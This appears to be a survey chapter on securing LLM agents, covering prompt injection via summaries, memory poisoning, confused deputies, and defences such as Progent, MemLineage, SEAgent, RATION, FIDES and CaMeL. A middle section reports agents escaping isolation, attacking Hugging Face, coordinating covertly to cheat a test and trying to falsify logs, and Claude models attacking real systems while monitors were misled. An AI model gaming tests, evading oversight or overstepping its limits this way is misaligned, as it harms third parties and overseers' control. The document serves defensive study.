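A summary of the conversation is harder to recognise as control state than settings or memories are. When a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can read, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the summary appeared in the conversation as a message from the user.

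This matters for systems that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the request and writes a list of permitted tools and arguments, which a separate program enforces. The original version writes one list per session. Fei and colleagues had the model write a new list for each request, because agents limited to the first list completed only 12 per cent of later tasks. With new lists, they completed 68 per cent. However, the model may base the new list on the summary.

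In one test, the user had stated which account should receive a payment, while an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed one. The program enforced its list of permissions correctly each time, but the attacker had influenced the list.

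The models that wrote the summaries often flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows the same kind of action based on a forged one. If the system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote it, then

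p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the texts the system would see in the two cases. It is 1 if the texts are always distinguishable and 0 if they are statistically identical. Any model therefore treats a perfect forgery the same way as the genuine record, which is an exact version of the problem with the forged bill.

Their remedy is to authenticate each of the user's messages on arrival and carry it word for word across compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the permissions reads only the authenticated messages. An attacker who tampers with these messages can cause a refusal but cannot obtain a permission. In 40 attacked runs of AgentDojo tasks, no action by the attacker succeeded. The method does not help when the user relies on a document for a detail, as with the bill, because authenticating the user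 does not establish who wrote the document.

### MemLineage: recording where memories came from

An agent could refuse to save any memory while untrusted text is in its context, but it would then forget much of what it learns from documents and web pages. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose keeping such memories and restricting what they can justify. Their system works in four steps:

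1. Each new memory receives a record of who wrote it, how far to trust it, and which earlier entries were in the model's context at the time. A digital signature covers the record, so nobody can change the trust level later without detection. A log that allows only additions keeps the history.
2. The system estimates how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one, as a weight between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, every entry in the context gets a weight of 1.
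3. The new memory inherits the worst trust level among the earlier entries whose weight exceeds a threshold.
4. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, a program outside the model checks the memories behind it. If they descend from untrusted content, the program can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a suspicious argument with a value from a trusted source.

The rule in step 3 is

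trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ },

where c is the new memory, p an earlier entry, w the weight and τ the threshold. Larger numbers mean less trust, from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for external ones. The untrusted level therefore survives any number of summaries, provided that every weight along the chain stays above the threshold.

A signature alone would not achieve this. If an agent summarises a malicious document and saves the summary, the signature correctly shows that the agent wrote it but not where the ideas came from. The main test compares the two approaches on scripted attacks.

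| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory from an unrecognised writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Poisoned memory that arrives through an accepted route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent's own summary of untrusted text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

These tests used no live model, so they show that the rules work as designed, not how often such attacks would succeed in practice. In a smaller test with live models, the agent saved a summary of an untrusted document in one session and recalled the summary in a second. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 25 per cent of 20 trials and gpt-5.4-mini in 20 per cent of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so, though the 95 per cent interval for gpt-5.3-codex's rate extends to 16 per cent.

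Ouyang and Hou also ran six pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking environment. Without a defence, one attack succeeded against an ordinary agent, and all six succeeded against an agent told to trust instructions in tool output. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded against either agent. When MemLineage could replace suspicious arguments, the ordinary agent completed five of the six tasks, compared with two without a defence. However, the benchmark supplied the correct payment details as trusted values, whereas a real system would first have to authenticate the bill.

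Withholding all memories, a cruder defence, also stopped the three scripted attacks, but it prevented all four harmless tasks in the same test, whereas MemLineage allowed them.

The weak point is the estimate of influence. If the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent with each further summary, it is about 0.22 by the fifth summary, below a threshold of 0.3. No earlier entry then counts, so the system treats the memory as trusted despite its untrusted origin. The same happens if the record omits the untrusted entry. Stricter settings blocked these attacks, but one of them also blocked actions based on a reminder that the user had saved directly.

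MemLineage would have limited SpAIware only if the harness had classed the outgoing request as a sensitive action. It would still have stored the attacker's instructions, and it would let a planted memory influence an ordinary answer. It does not protect a settings file like Amp's, and it assumes nobody has tampered with the model.

### Changes without an attacker

According to Embrace The Red, Amp could have changed its settings either on its own or when prompted by an attacker. A model may try to bypass permission restrictions that keep it from finishing a task. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 show that this can happen on a large scale.

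According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No person directed them to. The agents were largely trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

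The agents held these discussions through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages, but they also used it to store messages and reach the internet. The messages became control state because they governed what other agents did next. For example, when one agent paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

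Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for the inquiry they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some also tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring program would accept their cheating.

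The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This was a loss of control in the narrow sense, with no outside attacker, but not in the wider sense, because OpenAI noticed and stopped the tests. However, a team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in late May, and the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not see its significance. If the agents had also succeeded in falsifying logs, people would have found it even harder to understand what was happening. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, uses the same phrase on Planned Obsolescence and adds that it might be the last one.

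### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, whether or not it is malicious. An operating system treats every program as potentially hostile, and the paper proposes treating a model's requests the same way. Code outside the model, called a reference monitor, should decide whether to allow each action, and it must withstand attacks by the model.

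The paper gives two main reasons not to let a model decide what it is authorised to do. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, so the model may misread them. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, and an attacker can search for inputs that change it. If designers remove a permission from an explicit policy and enforcement works, everything the policy previously prohibited remains prohibited, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

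Critics reply that a sufficiently capable model will find a weakness in whatever confines it, and the OpenAI incident seems to support them. The paper answers that the controls there were incomplete, because they restricted direct connections but did not cover what the shared service could do for the agents. This diagnosis is fair, but one can say something similar after any escape. To answer the critics fully, designers would have to build complete controls around the large, general-purpose services that agents need, which the paper accepts is difficult.

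Another objection is that permitted actions can still cause harm. A coding agent with permission to edit a project can introduce a subtle fault through an ordinary edit, and a monitor that checks only permissions would miss it. The paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what people intended. Treating the model as untrusted is a sound basis for designing limits, but the outcome within those limits still depends on how the model behaves.

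### An environment thought to be closed

A policy can also fail because the people who wrote it misunderstood what a component does. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and that it had no internet access. It did have access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

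The network was connected to real machines, although Anthropic and Irregular had both treated it as closed and so assumed that an attack launched there would affect only simulated ones. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude could attack. Because this limit was missing from the start rather than removed by Claude, the incident was not a loss of control in the narrow sense. People had assigned the network the wrong role, and any analysis of forbidden paths based on that role would have missed the danger.

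In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as people intend. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised this view. It concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

Its main evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later showed the outputs from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that judgement in about 1 per cent of its steps. Part of this gap may be due to the original instructions, which said there was no internet access and which the copies did not see. But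 stronger evidence of a real network did not significantly change the model's actions. It abandoned its original approach only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet.

The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing in the context, but in 40 per cent when three more turns followed the reminder. An instruction in the context is therefore a weak substitute for a limit enforced outside the model.

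Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The harm came from how the model used that access.

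Monitoring is another possible safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what the monitor reads. Anthropic tested several monitors on the earlier incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably detected the behaviour. Monitors that examined the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. They relied on the untrusted component's account of the environment, when the network's own records could have shown whether it was simulated.

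## Least authority: limiting what each component can bring about

Isolation limits the harm a model can do, whether or not its information about its surroundings is accurate. Least authority extends this limit to every component, which should be able to bring about only what its task requires. This principle depends on four terms that people often use interchangeably.

- A **permission** allows one operation on one resource, such as reading a particular repository.
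- **Privilege** is the set of permissions that a component holds.
- **Authority** is everything a component can bring about, directly or through others.
- **Autonomy** is how much a component does without a person's decision.

An agent with hardly any permissions can have wide authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a group of household agents that receive one another's messages. One agent controls the door lock. Another, which the user installs from a third party, has web search as its only tool. This search agent has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search, so it broadcasts the request and the lock agent unlocks the door. The search agent's authority therefore includes unlocking the front door, even though it has no permission to use the lock. A search agent without hidden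 instructions can cause the same result if a web page injects the request.

### Confused deputies and capabilities

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, which is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. However, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. The paper also describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. To summarise one project's issues, the assistant needs two read-only tools on one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. A token restricted to reading that repository would have stopped the Pacman attack, but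 the assistant would need write access if the user's next task were to fix a failing build.

A developer can work out in advance which privileges an ordinary program needs. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that an agent's needs depend on a plan it hasn't yet made. An agent asked for a report could write it from local records or send those records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive, because the task doesn't require sharing the records.

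The lock agent is an example of a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler. To record usage statistics, the compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user lacked permission to do this directly, but the compiler did not distinguish its own permissions from the user's.

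Object-capability systems address this by combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. A capability is a reference that a program can use or pass on but cannot forge. Under this design, Hardy's user would have handed the compiler a reference to an output file instead of a name. The user had no reference to the billing file and so could not have passed one. (Some programming languages enforce the same discipline through types.)

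Most agents rely instead on ambient authority, which is permission a program already has, usually through the account it runs under, rather than permission passed along with a request. A coding agent's shell may have access to every key and open login on the developer's machine. In the Pacman attack, the server used the developer's token for every call, regardless of whose words had prompted it. The agent selected a repository by writing its name, and a model can write any name it has read. With capabilities, the request to look at the game's issues could have come with a reference to only the game's repository.

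Capabilities do not remove the need for a policy, because someone still has to decide which ones to pass on. Limits on individual agents may also fail to limit the task as a whole. In an example from Wei and Xiong, two agents are each allowed one purchase, and they buy the same thing twice.

### Rules for each task: Progent

As described earlier, an attacker could influence Progent's permissions through a summary of the conversation. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) explains the system with the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

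1. A model reads the user's request and writes the initial policy before the agent has seen anything untrusted. The policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. A program checks the name and arguments of every call before it runs. It blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. If a result might change what the task needs, the model proposes a new policy. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent email on Slack, so the model adds tools for reading email and posting messages.
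4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. A policy that allows nothing new takes effect at once. Any other needs approval from a person or a standing rule.

The solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows and P′ is the proposed replacement. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name, which needs no approval. One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this email fools the model that writes the policy, adding a tool for sending email would expand the policy, so the approver can refuse it.

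With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests, so the solver's check had no effect. The results show that the model usually wrote suitable rules. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent, and human review of the initial policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so this review may be practical.

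Progent does not stop attacks that use only the calls a task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a web page can still lead the agent to choose the attacker's kettle.

### Rules about paths: SEAgent

Progent's rules concern the call itself, while those of SEAgent, proposed by Ji and colleagues, concern how information reached the call. SEAgent's rules therefore closely resemble forbidden paths. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which the components subject to the rules cannot change them.

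Whoever runs the system writes the rules. Tools, agents and databases also need labels, such as whether a tool returns unfiltered content and how sensitive its actions are. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. While the agents work, a program builds a graph of which component has passed information to which. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with rules such as this one:

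tool A → any steps → tool B: deny if A returns unfiltered outside content and B makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity.

A similar rule for unverified agents prevents the search agent from opening the door through the lock agent, although Ji and colleagues demonstrate this only in a case study. If no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it, whereas Progent would block it. A forgotten rule can therefore let a harmful call through in SEAgent, while in Progent it can block a legitimate one.

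SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In AgentDojo, 39.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured completed work on different benchmarks. On a version of API-Bank, SEAgent produced correct calls in 74.7 per cent of one-tool tasks, compared with 70.3 per cent for the unprotected agent. In two-tool tasks, it did so in 71.3 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the unprotected agent. These figures do not measure how much of AgentDojo's ordinary work SEAgent would allow. A rule strict enough to stop an injection in the bill file would probably also stop the agent from paying the bill.

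SEAgent wrongly blocked two API-Bank tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock both tasks, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also mean that a stranger's text could affect what the agent writes to a health record.

### A budget of accumulated risk: RATION

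A series of permitted calls can do harm that no single call would. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, give the example of an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The policy permits each restart, but together they keep the service offline.

RATION takes its limits from the user's request and from records of similar tasks. A model extracts explicit constraints from the request, such as a named recipient, a maximum payment or a total of three emails. It also assigns the request to a task category. Each category has a list of expected tools and a set of thresholds, both derived from earlier runs. The thresholds apply to the number of calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95 per cent of the earlier runs stayed within.

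Before each call, a program checks the call and the running totals. It blocks calls that break an explicit constraint or use an unexpected tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 10 calls becomes 15 and then 22.5. The thresholds act as repeated warnings, and an agent can exceed them by continuing to try.

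Du and colleagues tested RATION and Progent with the same models on four benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | Progent | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5 / 86.0 | 7.1 / 80.9 | 0.0 / 83.6 |
| ASB | 46.8 / 77.8 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 80.0 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 / 68.3 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 1.4 / 63.3 |
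| DTap | 38.7 / 80.7 | 31.1 / 77.1 | 16.5 / 80.4 |

Progent did much worse on the harder benchmarks. On AgentDyn, where agents must change their plans, it blocked most ordinary work along with the attacks. On DTap, where an automated attacker generates the attacks instead of templates, it stopped few of them. RATION did better on both, but almost one attack in six still succeeded on DTap. RATION's designers ran this comparison, and the records it used came from other tasks in the same benchmarks, so they resemble the test tasks more closely than a new user's records would.

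Most of the improvement came from ordinary limits on calls, not from the thresholds. On AgentDyn, constraints on single actions reduced the attack success rate from 53.7 to 22.4 per cent. Explicit totals reduced it to 9.1 per cent, and the list of expected tools reduced it to 5.9 per cent. The thresholds then reduced it to 1.4 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks.

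The same limits can restrain an agent when no attacker is present. In one test, a web address the user had named returned a "not found" error. The agent then did something unsafe, such as probing addresses nobody had asked for, in 83.3 per cent of runs without a defence and in none with RATION.

### Elastic least privilege

Systems that widen permissions during a task often depend on a person to approve the change. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, which suggests that many users approve without much thought. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that gave them little insight or control. None of the 21 research systems they surveyed combined low user effort, formally defined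 rules and enforcement that does not rely on AI judgement.

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which limits how long an agent can hold extra authority. The agent's owner sets a small baseline, which the agent always holds, and an envelope, which is the most it may request. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations for every agent, such as all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. A separate program, the issuer, checks each request for more authority and grants approved requests as leases that expire. Holding extra authority uses up a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

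The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), with s = 1/(1 − φ).

Each w is the power of one grant, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for an agent that has made many recent requests. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. The value of s is 1.5 when the session has one of Meta's three properties and 3 when it has two, and the issuer always refuses a request that would add the third.

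In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, adds write access for another six minutes at 14 units a minute, and then gives up both permissions. This uses 93 units, whereas holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. The agent can see these figures in advance and choose the plan that uses fewer units.

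In another task, an injected issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The issuer refuses to let it publish because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. The issuer still refuses after the agent loses access to the repositories, because their contents remain in the agent's context. The ceiling stops the leak, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

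These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. Nobody has yet measured the effect on attacks or completed tasks, or tested whether a model would respond to the prices. The guarantees also require every action to go through the issuer, so one forgotten key on the developer's machine would undermine them.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses two kinds of influence, gatekeeping and composition. In gatekeeping, an agent cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. In composition, an agent's reach includes what other agents do under its influence, as with the search agent and the lock. Parisel calls the full set of actions within an agent's reach its "effective autonomy", which corresponds to authority as defined above.

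Parisel's method analyses a set of agents before they run:

1. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if it can write something that the other reads. If two agents can exchange messages, draw arrows both ways.
2. Keep the arrows that connect distant or sensitive parts of the organisation, using a threshold that the security team chooses.
3. Add the actions of every agent that can be reached along the arrows to the first agent's effective autonomy.
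4. Flag any agent whose reach is too wide, any arrow that nobody has authorised, and any harmful combination of influence and approval.

The distance between two actions on different resources is d = F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth in the organisation's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F increases from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. For two sensitive resources with F = 1.75, the distance is about 0.22 if they belong to different departments of the same division and about 0.88 if they belong to different divisions.

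In Parisel's example, one agent writes evidence for a review, and another reads the evidence and decides whether to release something to the first. Both have modest permissions, but the first agent can influence the decision about its own access. A coding agent that can edit its own settings is a simpler case, because it controls its own access.

The method is a screening tool, and Parisel reports no experiments with it. An arrow means only that influence is possible, so many warnings may be false. The distance also does not account for what an action does, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero.

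### What an approved command sets in motion

Rules on tools and arguments depend on a call's text showing what the call will do, but for many commands it doesn't. The developer command "npm run build", for example, runs whatever build script the project contains, which can start other programs or contact the network. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for cases where an approval record names the command correctly but omits some of its effects.

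One study compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran, using six broad classes of effect, such as starting a process, changing a file or using the network. In 40 cases, the record omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. General knowledge of what such commands do would have reduced this number to 17, and inspecting the project's files beforehand would have reduced it to 13. In one case, an approved package installation also ran a follow-up script and wrote a file in the project.

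These omissions are gaps in the records and do not show that anyone approved something they would have refused. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the evidence for each of the 40 also established that someone had approved that exact command and that the observed effects resulted from it. None passed the full test. A person who typed the same command would have caused the same effects.

The gaps still limit what any approval rule can achieve. Suppose a policy should allow a build that stays on the machine and stop one that downloads code. If the rule's only input is "npm run build" in both cases, it must treat them alike. Zhang and colleagues prove this even for rules that decide at random. The remedy is to give the rule more information or to confine the command while it runs.

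In a test on 17 new workflows, predicting effects from the project's files reduced missing effects from 10 to 3. However, the policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine where the run produced no further class of effect. A stricter rule would have required another approval in only seven cases, but it would have missed two of the seven runs that had effects beyond those the command implied.

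### Least authority with five tools

For the coding agent with five tools, the earlier policy forbade three paths unless a check intervened: private text reaching a public comment, an outsider's text reaching a shell command, and anything except the developer's own instruction reaching the agent's settings. The harness could give the agent only the tools each task needs, and shell commands could run in an environment that contains only the task's files, with no saved keys and no access to the settings.

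| Task | Tools needed | Forbidden paths that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues | Read public issues | None |
| Reproduce a reported crash in the public code | Read public issues; run shell commands | Outsider's text to shell command |
| Explain publicly how the private version avoids a bug | Read public issues; read private repository; post public comment | Private text to public comment |
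| Reproduce a reported crash in the private code and reply publicly | All except the settings tool | Both of the above |

Least authority removes the path to the settings from every task, because no task requires the agent to change its own permissions. The developer can make such changes by hand. Removing this path is the largest gain from least authority here, since an altered setting could remove the other checks. It depends on denying the shell access to the settings file.

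For the crash in the public code, a rule could allow only the command that runs the project's tests. But the tests run whatever scripts the project contains, and an outsider may have contributed one, so the restricted environment protects more than the rule does.

The last task needs untrusted content, private data, command execution and a way to publish, so no choice of tools can separate them. Rules on tool arguments help a little by restricting the agent to one private repository and one reply on one issue. This would keep the salary in the Pacman attack private if it was in another repository. But the rules cannot ensure that the reply contains only what the developer is willing to publish.

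Splitting the task between sessions does not solve this by itself. The session that reads the private code has to pass its findings to the one that writes the reply, and those findings may include the code. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that such tasks need either the owner's approval for that one use or a trusted step that cleans the text before another session receives it. An outsider's issue could still influence what the agent looks for, unless a separate model that never reads the issue plans the work.

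## Security labels and the isolation of the planning model

A planning model that never reads an outsider's issue cannot take instructions from it. To keep such text from the model, the harness has to identify what came from an outsider and track it as the agent summarises it, copies it and passes it between tools, which it can do with labels on the data.

### Lattices of labels

A label scheme needs one rule for where information may go and another for labelling anything made from several pieces of information. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described a model that supplies both, using a mathematical structure called a lattice. In a lattice, some labels rank above others, and any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the lowest label that ranks at least as high as both. Information may flow to a place with the same label or a higher one. Anything derived from two pieces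 of information gets the least upper bound of their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where z is derived from x and y, and ⊔ stands for the least upper bound.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the two kinds of label that matter for agents to work from the 1970s. Bell and La Padula (1973) dealt with confidentiality, which means that sensitive information must not flow to an unauthorised destination. Biba (1977) dealt with integrity, which means that untrusted information must not influence an action that requires trusted inputs.

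The simplest scheme has two confidentiality labels, public and secret, and two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Secret ranks above public. Under the flow rule, untrusted ranks above trusted because trusted data can safely go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse.

Each piece of data has one label of each kind. In the Pacman attack, the stranger's issue was untrusted and public, and the files in the private repository were trusted and secret. Neither combination ranks above the other, and their least upper bound is untrusted and secret. Everything the agent wrote after reading both would therefore have had that label, which is the highest in the scheme. A rule that keeps such text out of public pull requests would have stopped the leak.

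A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data. Only people on both lists may read something derived from two documents, so combining the labels means taking the intersection of the lists. Microsoft applies this to the user Alex, whose agent reads Priya's preview of the quarterly sales and Marco's question about it:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent may show its draft reply to Alex but may not send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the email's label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without approval.

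A reply's label depends on what the agent has read, whatever the reply says. A reply to Marco that said only "Sorry, not yet" would also have the label {Alex}. So would a reply to Priya, because it might reveal something from Marco's email. An agent that handled each email in a separate context would avoid both restrictions.

### Checking a call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic rules for checking a tool call:

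- **Trusted action:** a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, has the label trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.

The trusted-action rule prevents unsafe execution, and the permitted-flow rule prevents exfiltration. The permitted-flow rule limits what an injection can achieve but does not stop it from influencing the agent.

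A reference monitor outside the model applies these rules just before each call runs. It is reliable only if every call passes through it and neither the model nor an attacker can alter the labels. The monitor does not have to interpret any text. A paraphrased or encoded secret has the same label as the original, so disguising it does not get it past the monitor.

### How one item taints the whole context

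The harness has no simple way to tell which parts of the context influenced an output. To be safe, it assumes that all of them did and gives each output the least upper bound of all the labels in the context. Once the agent has read a single untrusted web page, all its later calls are untrusted, even those unrelated to the page.

In an ordinary program, a decision based on untrusted data restricts only the instructions that depend on it, and the restriction ends once the program has passed them. An agent makes a new decision after every observation, so the restriction never ends. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a design for agents that must change their plans, calls this problem label creep. In tests by Costa and colleagues, enforcing the rules made an ordinary agent fail more than half of its banking and Slack tasks.

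Some researchers try to work out which messages influenced a response, then regenerate it from those messages alone and give it a lower label. Another remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context altogether.

### The dual-model pattern

Simon Willison proposed such a separation in 2023 under the name "dual LLM pattern". It uses a privileged model, which plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three recent emails, to be sent to a colleague:

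1. The privileged model asks to read the emails. The harness stores them under a name such as EMAILS and shows the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarise EMAILS. The harness stores the result as SUMMARY, again without showing it.
3. The privileged model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and SUMMARY as arguments. The harness replaces SUMMARY with the text and sends it.

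An instruction hidden in one of the emails can make the quarantined model produce a wrong output, such as an empty summary. But it cannot change the recipient or start another action, because the planning model, which chooses the recipient and the actions, never receives the instruction.

The pattern works well when the user's request determines the steps, but less well when the next step depends on what the emails contain.

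### FIDES and its hidden variables

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to this pattern. It hides a result from the planner only if showing it would raise the label of the planner's context, so the planner can read the trusted parts of an email record while the untrusted body stays hidden. The planner may also open a hidden variable, but doing so taints its context.

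The designers illustrate a further option with a request to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them asks for a meeting:

1. The planner asks to read the emails, and FIDES puts their untrusted text into a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. The system forces the answer to be yes or no.
3. The planner opens this answer. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting's details in a fixed format, which stay hidden.
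4. The planner calls the calendar tool with the hidden details as its argument. FIDES checks the labels and fills in the details.

The label on the answer in step 2 also records its type. A yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of information, a choice from a fixed list somewhat more, and free text an unlimited amount. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. The attacker can still cause an unwanted meeting but cannot give the planner a new instruction.

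Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the typed answers from step 2. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with labels and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
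| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel, where the policy already allowed most tools and the model had trouble using variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were by design, such as refusing to make a payment based on an untrusted file.

After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. FIDES let 21 attacks through when its policy checks were off, so isolation alone did not account for the result. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. This tests the enforcement fairly, but a real organisation would have to identify those fields without knowing the attacks.

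### CaMeL and its generated program

CaMeL, a 2025 design from a team that included two of AgentDojo's creators, separates planning from untrusted text more strictly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and Girrens and Wang describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, before anyone has fetched any data.
2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program and calls the tools it names.
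3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities, though they differ from the unforgeable references of the same name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. A refusal ends the run.

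If an attacker alters a recipient's address in a document, the program will still contain the same steps, and the policy can block private data from being sent to an address from that document.

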